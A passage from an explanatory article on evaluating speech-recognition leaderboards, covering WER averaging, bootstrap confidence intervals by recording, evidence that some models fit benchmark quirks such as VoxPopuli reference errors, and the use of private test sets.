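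The geometric mean is the eighth root of the product of the eight WERs, so halving the WER on any one dataset has the same effect. An ordinary average depends on the change in percentage points. Reducing a WER from 25% to 24% on difficult interviews removes 4% of the errors, and reducing it from 2.4% to 1.4% on audiobooks removes 42%, but both improve the ordinary average by the same amount. A dataset with high error rates and large differences between systems, possibly CORAAL, can therefore have the most influence on a ranking by ordinary average.

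An average also changes when the organisers add datasets. Faisal (2026) reports in *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* that Cohere's new model, released in December, has an average WER of 4.39% and ranks first among open models and third overall. The article gives 6.26% for the previous model, up from 5.42% in March. Changes to the test sets are a likely reason for the increase, since one additional set with a WER of 13% would be enough to produce it. Comparing the new model's 4.39% with the old 5.42% would understate the improvement.

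One of the additions shows that models with similar WERs on the same dataset can still differ considerably in how well they transcribe specific values. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 workplace clips with 1,482 labelled values, such as phone numbers and file paths. The clips became part of the short track on 2 December. Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both have a WER near 10% on these clips, but a language model judge could recover 87.3% of the values from Whisper's transcripts and only 78.8% from Parakeet's.

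### Measuring uncertainty by recording

Small gaps on a leaderboard may be due to which recordings happen to be in the test. This uncertainty is usually estimated by treating the test as a random sample and calculating a confidence interval, but the interval depends on what counts as one observation. Words in the same recording share a speaker, a microphone and a subject, and a repetition loop can ruin thousands of them at once. Two thousand more words from the same TED talk add little information about how a system would do on another talk.

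The recording is therefore the better unit of analysis, which makes the sample size 16 for Rev16 and 11 for TED-LIUM. If the recordings are equally long and their WERs have a standard deviation of three points, the standard error of the overall WER is 3/√16 = 0.75 points for Rev16 and 3/√11 = 0.90 points for TED-LIUM. The 95% confidence intervals are then about ±1.6 and ±2.0 points. Treating Rev16's 180,000 words as independent would give only ±0.14 points at a WER of 10%, which is more than ten times too narrow.

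Real recordings differ in length, and a few failures can make their error rates very uneven. Bootstrap resampling deals with both without assuming a particular distribution. For a test set of R recordings, the procedure is:

1. For each recording i, count the errors eᵢ and the reference words nᵢ.
2. Draw R recordings at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
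3. Calculate the pooled WER of the draw, Σeᵢ / Σnᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

The system described earlier has a WER of 6% on nine recordings of equal length and 80% on a tenth, for a pooled WER of 13.4%. Its pooled WER in each draw depends on how many times the tenth recording comes up.

| Copies of the bad recording | Chance (%) | Pooled WER (%) |
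|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 38.7 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 28.2 |
| 4 or more | 1.3 | 35.6 or higher |

Resampling whole recordings gives a 95% interval of 6.0% to 28.2% for the first system's WER. Resampling individual words would give roughly 12.7% to 14.1%, because it would treat the bad recording as 800 unrelated mistakes. A second system with a WER of 10% on every recording scores 3.4 points better, but the first system beats it in 35% of the resamples, so ten recordings are too few to settle which is better.

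To compare two systems, evaluators should score both on the same draw and record the difference between their WERs each time. A bad telephone line usually raises both systems' WERs, so the difference varies less than either WER. If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the test does not establish which system is better.

For an average over several datasets, they should resample the recordings within each dataset. The standard error of the difference between two systems on the four-set long track is approximately

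SE = ¼ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + s₃²/n₃ + s₄²/n₄)

where n is the number of recordings in a dataset and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the systems from one recording to another. With 44, 125, 11 and 231 recordings and s set to three points throughout, the standard error is 0.27 points and the 95% interval about ±0.5. That is as large as the gap between Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 at 10.7% and Whisper large-v3 at 11.2% in March. The 11 TED talks alone would contribute 72% of the variance. In practice the talks probably vary less than this and the interviews more, but only scores for each recording would show by how much.

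The same principle applies to other related test material. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, had different synthetic voices read identical sentences, and resampled by sentence rather than by clip. If one speaker appears in several recordings, resampling by speaker is safer.

Bootstrapping can't make up for a small sample. With only 11 recordings, the intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow, and if none of the 11 contains a repetition loop, none of the draws will either. Bootstrapping also measures only the uncertainty from the choice of recordings, so it misses the effect of a wrong reference transcript or a badly chosen decoding setting, which is the same in every draw.

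### Contamination and fitting to the test

Confidence intervals also can't show whether a model has trained on the test data. The public sets have been available for years, and many developers don't disclose all their training data. A model may have trained on the test audio, on its transcripts, or on very similar material chosen to improve its benchmark scores. Lebryk and colleagues cite earlier work that found test transcripts in the training text of language models now used as decoders, though the effect on WER was fairly small.

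Researchers at the voice AI company Hume looked for a wider problem, in which a model relies on peculiarities of a benchmark instead of transcribing the audio. Their main test used mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. If the speaker says "in a role" and the reference has "in a position", a model that follows the audio should produce "role". To find these mistakes, the researchers ran four models and flagged the 1,113 places where all four differed from the reference in the same way. People who had corrected part of the set by hand had also changed 93% of the flagged places.

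They then counted how often each of 11 open models reproduced the mistakes. They did the same with European Parliament speeches from June 2026, recorded after the models' training ended.

| Model | Reference errors reproduced, VoxPopuli (%) | Reference errors reproduced, 2026 speeches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 12 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23 | 15 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21 | 12 |
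| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 19 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9 | 9 |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini 3B | 4 | 13 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 7 |

The six models with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli were also the six that reproduced its mistakes most often. On the new speeches, the gap between Cohere and Whisper shrank from 28 points to 5. Whisper was not one of the four models used to flag the mistakes, so its low rate isn't a result of how the researchers chose those mistakes. Phi-4 is an exception, with almost the same rate on both sets.

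In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird give the example of a speaker who opens with "Thank you, Mr President". The reference transcript omits "Thank you", and so did six of the 11 models. All 11 included it when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentence. The six models could evidently recognise the words but left them out when the recording sounded like VoxPopuli.

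Changing the surrounding audio had a similar effect. When Lebryk and colleagues added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of the VoxPopuli clips, Cohere's rate fell from 30% to 6% and Canary Qwen's from 23% to 5%. Adding more VoxPopuli audio left the rates unchanged.

In another test, the researchers silenced numbers in the recordings. The best models still wrote the correct number in up to about 40% of the LibriSpeech examples, and several did so less often on audiobooks recorded in 2026. Some numbers are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, so correct guesses alone are weak evidence that some models use cues specific to the benchmark. The drop on new recordings is better evidence of this.

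These results don't establish that the developers trained on the test clips. Selecting model versions by their benchmark scores could also produce the pattern. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, treats the first two tests as evidence of memorisation, but Lebryk and colleagues say they don't yet understand how the behaviour arises. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion, but this overlap doesn't explain the behaviour, since the models with high rates reproduced 22% of the mistakes for those speakers and 26% for the others.

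The flagged mistakes affect about 3% of VoxPopuli's reference words. By a rough estimate, a model that reproduced 30% of them would lower its measured WER on VoxPopuli by about 0.9 points and its average over the eight short sets by about 0.1. That 0.1-point drop is twice Cohere's lead over Zoom in March, so it could decide first place, although the researchers did not test Zoom's system. It explains very little of Canary Qwen's 1.8-point lead over Whisper on the short track, though similar fitting to the other seven sets might explain more. The study did not test the earnings calls, TED talks or CORAAL interviews that make up the long track.

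### Private and newly recorded test sets

Using datasets whose licences forbid commercial use gave the leaderboard a partial safeguard. In May 2026 Hugging Face added 11 private sets, nearly 30 hours in total, from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. They contain scripted and conversational English with Australian, Canadian, Indian, American and British accents. Developers submit a model, and the organisers run it on the private audio. The site publishes averages for groups such as conversational speech or non-American accents, but not scores for individual sets, so that developers can't tune a model to one supplier or accent.

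Both companies also sell training data to speech recognition developers. Hugging Face asked them not to supply the test recordings to customers, but acknowledges that similar recordings from the same company could still give a model an advantage. It weights the two suppliers equally to limit this advantage. It also leaves the private sets out of the default average, though users can include them to see how each system's rank changes. Because the sets are private, outside researchers can't check the reference transcripts for mistakes like those in VoxPopuli.

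Since August the leaderboard has also had a "Benchmark fitting" tab, which shows how often models reproduce VoxPopuli's reference errors and how closely they match each dataset's spelling. In November, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more varieties of English. Nigerian speech is particularly scarce in the older long sets.

New public recordings such as those in Earnings25 can be relied on as unseen test data only for a limited time. Bloomberg's team released the audio and transcripts in 2026, and later models may have trained on them. Private long recordings would stay useful for longer. All four sets in the March long track are public, and the newest earnings calls in them have been available since 2022.
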